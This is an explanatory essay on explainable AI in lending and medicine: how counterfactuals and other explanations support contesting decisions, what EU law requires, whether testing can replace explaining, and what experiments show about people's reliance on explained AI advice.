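- **Anchors.** This method finds a short rule that is nearly always enough to produce the decision. In the German data, one rule refused people with a low checking-account balance who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. Someone might reply that good savings should be enough for such a loan. If so, the model is wrong about some of the people covered by both rules, but not necessarily about this applicant.

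All of this assumes that common sense is right. But a bank can properly refuse a loan to a 17-year-old and grant one to an almost identical 18-year-old, and a very high income can indicate irregular self-employment.

The German example is also extreme. The researchers searched all the refused applicants for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and they used a deliberately overgrown decision tree. The tree was right 68 per cent of the time, which is worse than approving everyone, since 70 per cent of the people in the data were good risks. The proofs do not depend on this example, but a competent bank will rarely give applicants such a strange explanation.

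How much the result matters depends on what a challenge has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask for evidence that would justify reversing the decision. Huang and Grote ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review, and the 38 extra marks should probably meet that standard. A less striking conflict might not, since nearly every model makes some errors.

Huang and Grote treat discrimination differently. If a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have got the loan had she been white, with everything else unchanged, they think she has grounds to demand a reversal. She does not need to show that she would have repaid, because she objects to the bank's use of her race, not to the accuracy of its estimate.

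### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving applicants three other kinds of evidence.

Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers they start from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 60 would refuse the applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

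The disagreement shows that the bank's choice between equally good models decided her case, which is a good reason to have a person review it. It also shows that there is an error somewhere among the models, much as a counterfactual shows one somewhere among similar applicants. But it does not mean that her refusal has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the mistakes all belong to the 40 models that would have approved her. Agreement would not prove the refusal right, since all 100 models could share a mistake.

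An applicant can challenge a bank's decision if it was based on wrong data about her. The bank may have recorded a debt twice, or confused her with someone of the same name who lost a court case. If she can prove the error, and the model approves her with the correct data, the bank should reverse its decision, because its only reason to refuse would be doubt about its own model. To challenge the decision this way, she needs to see the data the bank used and run the model on corrected values.

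A person can challenge a decision with overruling evidence, which is important information that the data left out, even if the data are correct. The applicant who recently moved from abroad could show the bank her long record with a foreign lender, and a student accused of cheating could produce earlier drafts of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that decisions should use all the available evidence, and offer a proof that doing so never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions.

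The proof works if both kinds of error are equally bad, which corresponds to a limit of 50 per cent. A bank that refuses anyone with a risk of default above 20 per cent treats a default as four times as bad as turning away someone who would repay. Fuller evidence then reduces the expected cost of the bank's errors, so the principle still holds, but applicants can expect less from it than the proof suggests, because the bank may identify more people just over the limit and refuse them, which can increase the number of errors.

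The bank's model has no input for foreign credit records, so someone has to judge how much this one should lower the estimated risk. Applicants also tend to submit only evidence that helps them, and a sensible officer will allow for that.

Of the three, wrong data gives the applicant the clearest case, and she hardly needs explainable AI to make it.

### What a single counterfactual misses

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion by going through the ways a decision can go wrong. In one of their examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its outdated records show too much debt for her income. A counterfactual explanation would expose the error if it gave the maximum debt-to-income ratio for approval and she knew that hers was already lower. But it might equally give the larger down payment she would need, which would not reveal the error. Showing her the file would be easier and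 more reliable.

A model can also be right in general but wrong about an unusual person. Yaojun, a vegan, learns that the model would not have rated him at high risk of chronic fatigue if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain little iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual lets him challenge the rating if he knows enough medicine to connect his diet, iron and thalassaemia.

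A model can discriminate based on a combination of characteristics. For example, it might reject a non-white woman and still reject her if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule this out, someone has to check each characteristic alone and in every combination. Two characteristics require three checks, and ten require 1,023.

Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to challenge a decision. Behm could have shown that a better personality score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness lowered the score and did not affect his work. He had past job reports to support this, but another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such evidence.

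Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people query the model themselves, up to some limit. Behm could have asked what would have happened with a different test score, and then with a different race, without relying on the employer to pick the relevant comparison. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access of this kind, mainly so that people can test corrected data.

The limit on queries is needed because someone who asks enough questions may be able to copy the model or infer private facts about the people in its training data. But a small number of queries is easy to waste. Behm, for example, knew about his illness but might never have guessed that the test was connected with it. Huang and Grote adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers who know the law, the field and earlier disputes help people choose their questions. They admit that this would be expensive, and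 that better-informed applicants could use what they learn to game the model. If the cost is too high for ordinary loans, banks could at least let applicants see their own data and make a few queries without a case worker.

They also assume that the decision is fully automated. In decision support, the applicant also has to find out what the loan officer did with the score. The officer may have misread a correct score, or may have already corrected the error that the applicant is complaining about.

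### Explanations from an interested party

A bank that explains a refusal gives the applicant evidence they could use against it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022) that most situations in which people ask for explanations involve a similar conflict of interest. The bank chooses the explanation method and its settings, and different choices can produce different explanations. There is usually no agreed way to tell which is right, so the applicant cannot show that the bank chose badly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the law's transparency aims, and that lawmakers should state those aims more clearly and look for other ways to achieve them.

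The bank could withhold an explanation from a rejected applicant without lying. Suppose she would have got the loan if she had asked for €3,000 less, or if she had lived two streets away. Both explanations are true, but the bank could tell her only about the amount. A developer who uses the same methods to debug a model doesn't have the bank's incentive to withhold an explanation, so having more than one does less harm.

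Some philosophers call this selection "explanation hacking" and propose requiring organisations to give the explanation that best conveys why the decision happened. Huang and Grote think this is not enough, because an applicant should be able to contest a refusal if her race changed the outcome, even if it was not the main reason.

Explanations might also benefit the bank more than the applicant. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue in *Lost in Translation* that the law requires people to give reasons partly because they decide more carefully when they expect to justify themselves. Requiring a model to produce explanations doesn't make it more careful in this way, but the explanations can still make people trust the system, even if it hasn't improved. This argument is weaker for decision support, because a loan officer who must sign the explanation might well take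 more care.

Regulators could limit the bank's discretion by fixing the method and its settings in advance, or by letting applicants choose the questions. Neither would help if the bank's answers were false. A credit agency may have given a false explanation in the dispute behind *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information that showed her to have very good credit. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information was false. She could not have found out from the explanation alone whether this was a mistake or something worse.

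### The legal right to an explanation

European law now gives applicants several overlapping rights:

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, based solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic involved; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
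| Consumer Credit Directive (2023), Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and the decision | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems, including credit scoring, that significantly affect her | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |

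The word "solely" in the GDPR seems to exclude decision support. The Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision.

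The CJEU disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it, since a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Otherwise, the agency would not have had to explain the score to the customer, and the lender could not have done so because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. Article 22 prohibits such automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

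It is less clear how the judgment applies when a bank's loan officer uses a score from the bank's own model. If she refuses nearly everyone above the limit, the same reasoning suggests that the score is the real decision. But the judgment concerned two separate companies, and the bank already has the information that the lender in that case lacked. If the officer often overrides the score, Article 22 probably does not apply.

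In the Austrian case, the CJEU found a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15, and said its main purpose is to let people give their view and contest the decision. The organisation must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

This in effect requires explanations to be both faithful and easy to understand. A plausible explanation would fail if it did not match the calculation. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This gives someone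 other than the company a chance to check the explanation.

The Consumer Credit Directive fits the bank's case better, because it covers assessments that merely involve automated processing. An applicant can ask for an explanation and a review even if an officer made the final decision. The lender must also tell refused applicants that it used automated processing and how they can contest the result. The directive applies through national laws and generally covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

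Article 86 of the AI Act also applies outside credit, in areas such as hiring and public benefits, and it covers decisions in which a person takes part. It seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the high-risk rules, which were postponed to December 2027 for uses such as lending. But Article 86 only covers high-risk systems, and the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a refused borrower will often rely on the directive instead.

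### Whether current methods meet these rules

Several researchers have compared the legal requirements with what explanation methods can deliver. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rated ten methods for properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted the ratings by what they took each article to require. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors with 0.68. LIME's ratings work out at 0.40. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, did well on brevity but got the lowest mark for stability, because running it again can produce different advice for the same person.

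Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores do not prove compliance. The ratings are also opinions, which ChatGPT first proposed and the researchers all revised after reading the literature. SHAP received the highest rating for including every feature that matters and no others. That is hard to reconcile with experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP did about as well as guessing at identifying whether the output was sensitive to a feature. A bank that chose SHAP because of this ranking could still give an applicant a misleading explanation of why it refused her.

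Freiesleben and colleagues go further, arguing that explanations from such methods should not count as an adequate effort to respect the right to contest. In their reading, the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence they recommend. The argument is strongest for evidence of wrong data, since Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and the CJEU says they must be able to check that it is correct. The right to express a view also fits overruling evidence fairly well, although the GDPR does not specify how much weight the bank must give it.

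The legal argument about disagreement between models relies on a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise errors. A court would have to interpret this very broadly to require a bank to train dozens of extra models and tell each applicant how many of them would have approved her.

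## The case for testing instead of explaining

Some philosophers think a bank or hospital should show through testing that its system works instead of explaining its decisions. They doubt European lawmakers' assumption that people benefit from explanations of decisions about them. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known argument for testing instead of explaining in 2019, writing about medicine.

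### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks they were right to, because experience and trials can show that a treatment helps even if nobody knows why.

Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later refuted this theory. Another trial tested beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer. Researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements had higher rates of cancer and death than those who were not.

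London concludes that where people know little about causes, as in much of medicine, proven accuracy should count for more than an explanation. If a hospital rejects an opaque system for a less accurate one that it can understand, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. This harm arises only if the understandable system is less accurate, and Buijsman (2026) notes in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that studies have found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

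London calls for demanding tests. Developers should name the exact task a system is for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should also test the system on data from varied settings, compare it with existing practice in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep checking it once it is in use.

He applies this to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating correctly predicted their risk of death under usual care, which for them included intensive care. Using the model to decide who could go without that care would have been a mistake, because nobody had tested it for that purpose. This is a fair point, but researchers spotted the danger by reading a model rather than testing one.

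Buijsman's earlier paper, *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), questions the comparison with drugs. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can say that she prescribed it because her patient has bipolar disorder and trials show that lithium helps people with the condition. An opaque diagnostic system takes over part of that reasoning. If she can say only that the system is usually right, a colleague can't check whether its diagnosis allowed for the patient's overactive thyroid, which can cause similar symptoms. A good track record is still a reason to believe the diagnosis, but it isn't specific to this patient.

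In *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, Chan (2023) argues that doctors who cannot explain their decisions give less effective and less respectful care, even if the AI they use is reliable. Chan would allow black boxes only for patients in desperate situations, or as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions the doctor can confirm independently, as a writer does with a spellchecker.

Improving accuracy can also fail to address what people are arguing about. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, families often dispute a decision to stop treatment partly because doctors have not made clear whether the treatment is hopeless or the hospital is rationing it. A more accurate prognosis would not show which reason applies, but the doctors could tell the family without explaining the model.

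### Other means to the same ends

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who demand it usually want something else. She thinks they can often get that in other ways:

- **Justified belief.** A loan officer can be justified in believing a score if the process behind it is reliable, even if she can't say what makes it reliable. Philosophers call this view reliabilism.
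- **Avoiding discrimination.** A bank can compare its model's results for different groups and look for bias in the training data.
- **Combining judgements.** An officer who has to weigh the model's score against her own opinion needs to know what information the model uses, but not every step of the calculation.

Knowing which features a model responds to helps an officer judge how much weight to give its agreement. Suppose the officer and the model each judge 80 per cent of applicants correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right for 64 per cent of applicants and both are wrong for 4 per cent, so when they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time. If they use the same evidence in the same way, their agreement adds nothing, and they are right only 80 per cent of the time. Krishnan thinks people can find out which features a model responds to by studying its training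 data and testing it.

This is less helpful when the two disagree. With independent errors, they disagree about 32 per cent of applicants, and each is right about half of those. Buijsman points out that when two people disagree, we ask for their reasons and see whose are better. A list of features can't resolve the disagreement if both sides used the same features and reached different conclusions. Krishnan accepts that interpretability may be needed for some purposes, such as scientific discovery or winning public trust.

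Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, goes further, claiming that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with the black box is both necessary and sufficient. A loan officer who has seen thousands of scores, and knows which borrowers repaid, probably learns when to rely on the model. But she never finds out whether the people she refused would have repaid, and an applicant may see only one score.

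### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. One of his examples is a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks such a system needs no explanation because an operator without it would have missed the same cases. He does mention a worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

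Refusing someone a loan does require an explanation, and here he sees a dilemma:

- If the bank knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and has no need for machine learning.
- If it does not know, nobody can use an explanation to check the decision. Robbins compares this to an AI painter that gives a reason for every brushstroke. There is no agreed list of good reasons for a brushstroke, so nobody could reject one on the strength of its explanation.

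He concludes that banks should use hand-written rules for loans and that opaque models should be used only for decisions that need no explanation. So, unlike London, he does not think good test results can replace an explanation when a decision needs one.

The first half of the dilemma leaves out the case where a bank knows which factors are acceptable but not how much each should count. Lenders can agree that income, debt and missed payments are legitimate grounds and that race and height are not. They would struggle to say how much extra income makes up for a missed payment, or whether that amount differs for a 25-year-old. A learning program can estimate these weights from past loans, and an officer can still check the explanation for unacceptable factors. The readable credit model that won recognition from FICO worked this way.

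Buijsman adds that people can often judge reasons they could not have written down as rules. Most of us can tell whether a driver braked for a good reason, or whether someone recognised a cat by the right features. Writing exact rules for braking or for recognising cats is very hard, which is why programmers turned to machine learning.

This reply only partly resolves the dilemma. An explanation lets the officer object to a factor, but usually not to its weight. If a chart shows that two missed payments lowered the score by 12 points, she can't tell whether it should have been 8 without repayment records. The same is true of a factor nobody had thought of. Robbins imagines a diagnostic system that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors would not know whether this was a good reason, but they could test whether the colour is correlated with the disease.

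### A double standard

Nobody asks a loan officer to explain a decision with a record of her brain activity. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) describes for the British Psychological Society, also think we ask more of algorithms because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide. People also often misreport the reasons for their own decisions.

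Hill breaks the argument into two premises in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise seems doubtful, because human decisions might be too opaque too. If a bank's officers have never had to justify their refusals, that could be a reason to demand more of them.

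The first premise depends on what we mean by transparency. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) accepts that the brain is a black box, but points out that we can talk to a person who made a decision. If an officer tells a self-employed applicant that his accounts were missing, he can send them. Even if that was not her real reason, she then has to reconsider her decision or find another reason for it.

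In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a higher standard for algorithms than for people in some situations. One plausible reason is that a fault in a bank's model affects everyone who applies, while an officer's prejudice affects only the people she deals with, and a colleague may not share it.

### Against a general right to explanation

Explanations could be good for people without anyone having a right to them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that a right must also justify the burden it puts on others, and that a right to explanation may require something impossible. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her short loan history. She may reasonably want to know why that matters. The length of a loan history could show how well people handle debt, or it could simply correlate with wealth, which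 would be a less fair basis for refusing her. Taylor thinks she is asking for the kind of reason people have for their actions, which a model doesn't have. The bank may have such a reason but often keeps it secret. Making banks answer such questions would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers.

Taylor suggests judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to that without knowing how it came about. But Taylor admits it is unclear how well this would protect fairness and personal autonomy. An applicant who learns that a bank's approval rates are fair overall still doesn't know what she could change to get a loan.

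Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity alone is not a strong objection, because many legal safeguards exist for unusual cases and nobody can tell in advance which refusals are mistaken. A better objection is that the explanations people receive may not expose the mistake, as counterfactual explanations often fail to do.

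### Where test results stop applying

Testing also has limits. Developers usually estimate a model's error rate in use by measuring it on cases they kept out of training. Huang and Grote note that this works if there are enough test cases and the new cases come from the same population. The first condition is easy to check. With 1,000 test cases and an error rate of 10 per cent, chance makes the estimate uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way. The second is harder to check, because the bank can't calculate from the test cases how much its applicants will change.

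Suppose the model is wrong about 8 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 30 per cent of recent immigrants. If recent immigrants make up 5 per cent of the test cases, the overall error rate is 9.1 per cent. If the bank then opens branches in new areas and recent immigrants come to make up 30 per cent of applicants, the error rate rises to 14.6 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

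The 9.1 per cent figure was always misleading for a recent immigrant. The bank could report her group's error rate separately, but only 50 of the 1,000 test cases would involve recent immigrants, so that estimate would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. If the bank divided the cases into smaller groups, such as self-employed recent immigrants, it would soon have too few to estimate a rate.

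This also weakens London's comparison with drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) quotes a critic who says that drug trial results often carry over to ordinary care, while a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. Patients at the two hospitals have much the same biology, but the hospitals may use different scanners and keep different records. London's continued checks would help, but they reveal a failure only after it has affected people. For loans, detecting a failure could take years.

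Software can warn an officer that an application looks unlike the training data. Buijsman objects that such a warning does not show whether the model is handling the unusual case sensibly or absurdly. An explanation might show this, if the officer knows enough to judge it.

A test of the model alone also leaves out the person who uses it. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with help from a system that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually stuck to their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85 per cent accurate system than with a 75 per cent accurate one, and put in less effort. These are good reasons to test the person and the system together, which London's trials would do. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque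 system still leads to better decisions, no one can object to it on the basis of outcomes.

Finally, someone has to choose what to test for. More tests of how well the health-care algorithm predicted cost would not have shown that it overlooked sick patients. London would rightly say that the hospital should have tested for that, but the hospital first had to realise that predicting cost was different from identifying sick patients.

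### What explanations have caught

Some researchers use explanations to look for models that do well in tests but fail in the real world. Huang and Grote report that others think explanations are best used as a sanity check, and that preparing the data better or automatically checking for unfamiliar cases is more efficient.

The evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and few clearly show a post hoc explanation revealing a problem that testing could not. Researchers found the asthma problem with a model simple enough to read directly. In the wolf experiment, the researchers deliberately chose training pictures of wolves in snow, so they already knew about the flaw. LIME did expose the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers, but the classifier's poor results on websites also showed that something was wrong.

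Testing has caught faults that explanations would probably have missed, such as the bias in the health-care algorithm. Robbins describes a system that detects cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour isn't among the reasons for its answers, so listing those reasons would not show the problem. Some faults are hard to anticipate by either method, as when Tesla's driving software misidentified the full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

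None of this shows how often explanations reveal faults, because nobody has counted the faults they did not reveal. Explanations may be most useful for deciding what to test next. The newsgroup explanations, for instance, required only the messages already at hand, whereas a developer would have had to doubt those messages before thinking to collect the websites.

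## Do explanations improve decisions?

Hospitals and banks mostly buy decision support hoping it will improve their staff's decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers give some people a system's advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then compare how often each group gets the right answer.

By 2020, several experiments had reported that people did better with explained AI advice than on their own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) points out that in these experiments the AI system did better still by itself. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with help, but the system was right 87 per cent of the time. The system also outperformed the people it assisted in experiments on loan defaults, house prices and low blood oxygen. Explanations could have improved people's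 results just by persuading them to copy the system, in which case the people were not needed.

### People and systems of equal skill

Bansal and his co-authors chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The system got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions right. Workers judging reviews earned 5 cents for every correct answer and a bonus if they scored above 90 per cent, which they could not do just by copying the system.

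Everyone with AI help saw the system's answer and how confident it was, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually LIME's highlighting of influential words, and for the LSAT it was a short argument based on a test-preparation book. People who saw only the answer and the confidence judged 89 per cent of beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the system alone and 82 per cent for people alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights scored 88 per cent. On the other two tasks, too, people did better with the system's help, but explanations added no significant improvement.

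On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations supporting the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, possibly because most people could spot the system's errors there without help.

The researchers also tried presenting the case for the second-best answer whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with low-confidence advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. An LSAT question has four options, so someone who rejects the system's answer still has to pick the right one from the other three.

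### Measuring appropriate reliance

People can fall short of appropriate reliance by accepting wrong advice (overreliance) or rejecting correct advice (underreliance). Decision accuracy alone does not distinguish between these errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a loan officer looks at 100 old applications whose outcomes the bank knows. For each one she predicts repayment or default, sees the model's prediction, and may then change her mind. Explanations make her follow the model more often:

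| Before she sees the advice | Applications | Finally right, without explanations | Finally right, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 15 | 19 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 80 |

Her accuracy rises by a point, but only because she now follows the model almost every time, so the bank would do as well by running the model without her.

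The traditional measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person accepts. Here it rises from 16 cases out of 20 without explanations to 19 with them. But in 10 of the 20 cases the officer had already made the same mistake, so the advice did not mislead her. A newer approach counts only the cases in which she and the model initially disagreed. When the model was right, she switched to its answer 15 times out of 20 without explanations and 19 times with them. When it was wrong, she kept her own answer 4 times out of 10 without explanations and once with them.

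In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's decisions. Ten used the traditional approach and ten used the newer one, which makes their results hard to compare. Raees and Papangelis also warn against using reported trust as a substitute, since people may trust a system simply because it agrees with them.

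Twenty of the 22 studies asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, as the newer measures require. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such designs reduce overreliance by themselves. An officer who sees the model's score as soon as she opens a file might therefore rely on it more than the participants did. Twenty of the studies also used lay people, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

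### Explanations that are easy to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took as much effort as doing the task. For example, a system might explain its estimate of a meal's calories by listing an estimate for each ingredient. To check this, a person has to guess the calories in every ingredient and add them up, which is about as hard as guessing the total.

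The researchers tested this idea with mazes, the example that Fok and Weld later used. Across five experiments, 731 online workers tried to pick the correct exit from four in each maze. A simulated system suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time. Some workers also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

Drawing the route on the maze made no difference to overreliance when mazes were 10 squares wide, and had no clear effect at 25 squares. At 50 squares, where solving the maze alone was a lot of work, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Written directions such as "left, up, right", which people had to trace themselves, were no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also overrelied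 less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

So overreliance is at least partly a choice about effort, and designers can influence it. But the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. A SHAP chart for a mistaken credit score may look normal, so the officer could study it carefully and still find nothing wrong.

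People may also skip an explanation. In Spillner's experiment, 283 online participants predicted which university students would drop out. They answered first, then saw a suggestion from a system that was right 73 per cent of the time, usually with an explanation of which facts had mattered. They spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 45 per cent of cases. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect answer, and 87 per cent of the participants shown it did not follow it.

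These participants had some excuse, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the system agreed with the answer they had already given. People generally spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them. Final decisions made in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took more than twenty. People probably took longer over the harder cases. Skimming may be sensible when most advice is good, but it makes explanations a weak safeguard against occasional bad advice.

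### Clinicians and biased advice

Checking an explanation may also require knowledge that the explanation does not supply. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI, then six with it. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

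For three of the six patients, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. The advice changed this as follows:

| Model | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

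According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have been a warning, but a clinician who sees a bright patch over a bone has to work out that the model is responding to the patient's age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. That is much harder than recognising that a route through a wall is a mistake.

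Heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The plausible range ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a larger benefit is possible. But the experiment gives hospitals little reason to rely on heatmaps to protect patients from a biased model.

Later evidence from clinicians is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, rated only eight of its studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time when working alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI prediction, and 88.5 per cent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the prediction. The last gain was not significant, and because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in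 that order, some of it could have come from looking at the scans again.

Other studies can't isolate the effect of explanations. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), a randomised study, physicians gave a correct diagnosis in 75 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant and 65 per cent without one. Everyone who got help got the whole assistant, so the difference can't be attributed to explanations alone. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the advice was correct. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to follow it will appear to help, including a persuasive explanation that would also have led them to accept mistakes.

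### Combining the experiments

Experiments differ so much that researchers have tried to combine their results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the average is 2.3 points lower.

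On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Neither seeing explanations nor seeing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. When people were better, the combination usually beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

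The average effect of explanations was close to zero, but the results varied a great deal, and explanations could have helped in some experiments and done harm in others. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a pattern in the 74 papers behind the analysis. They recorded whether people had received feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each case. Only 10 papers included any feedback.

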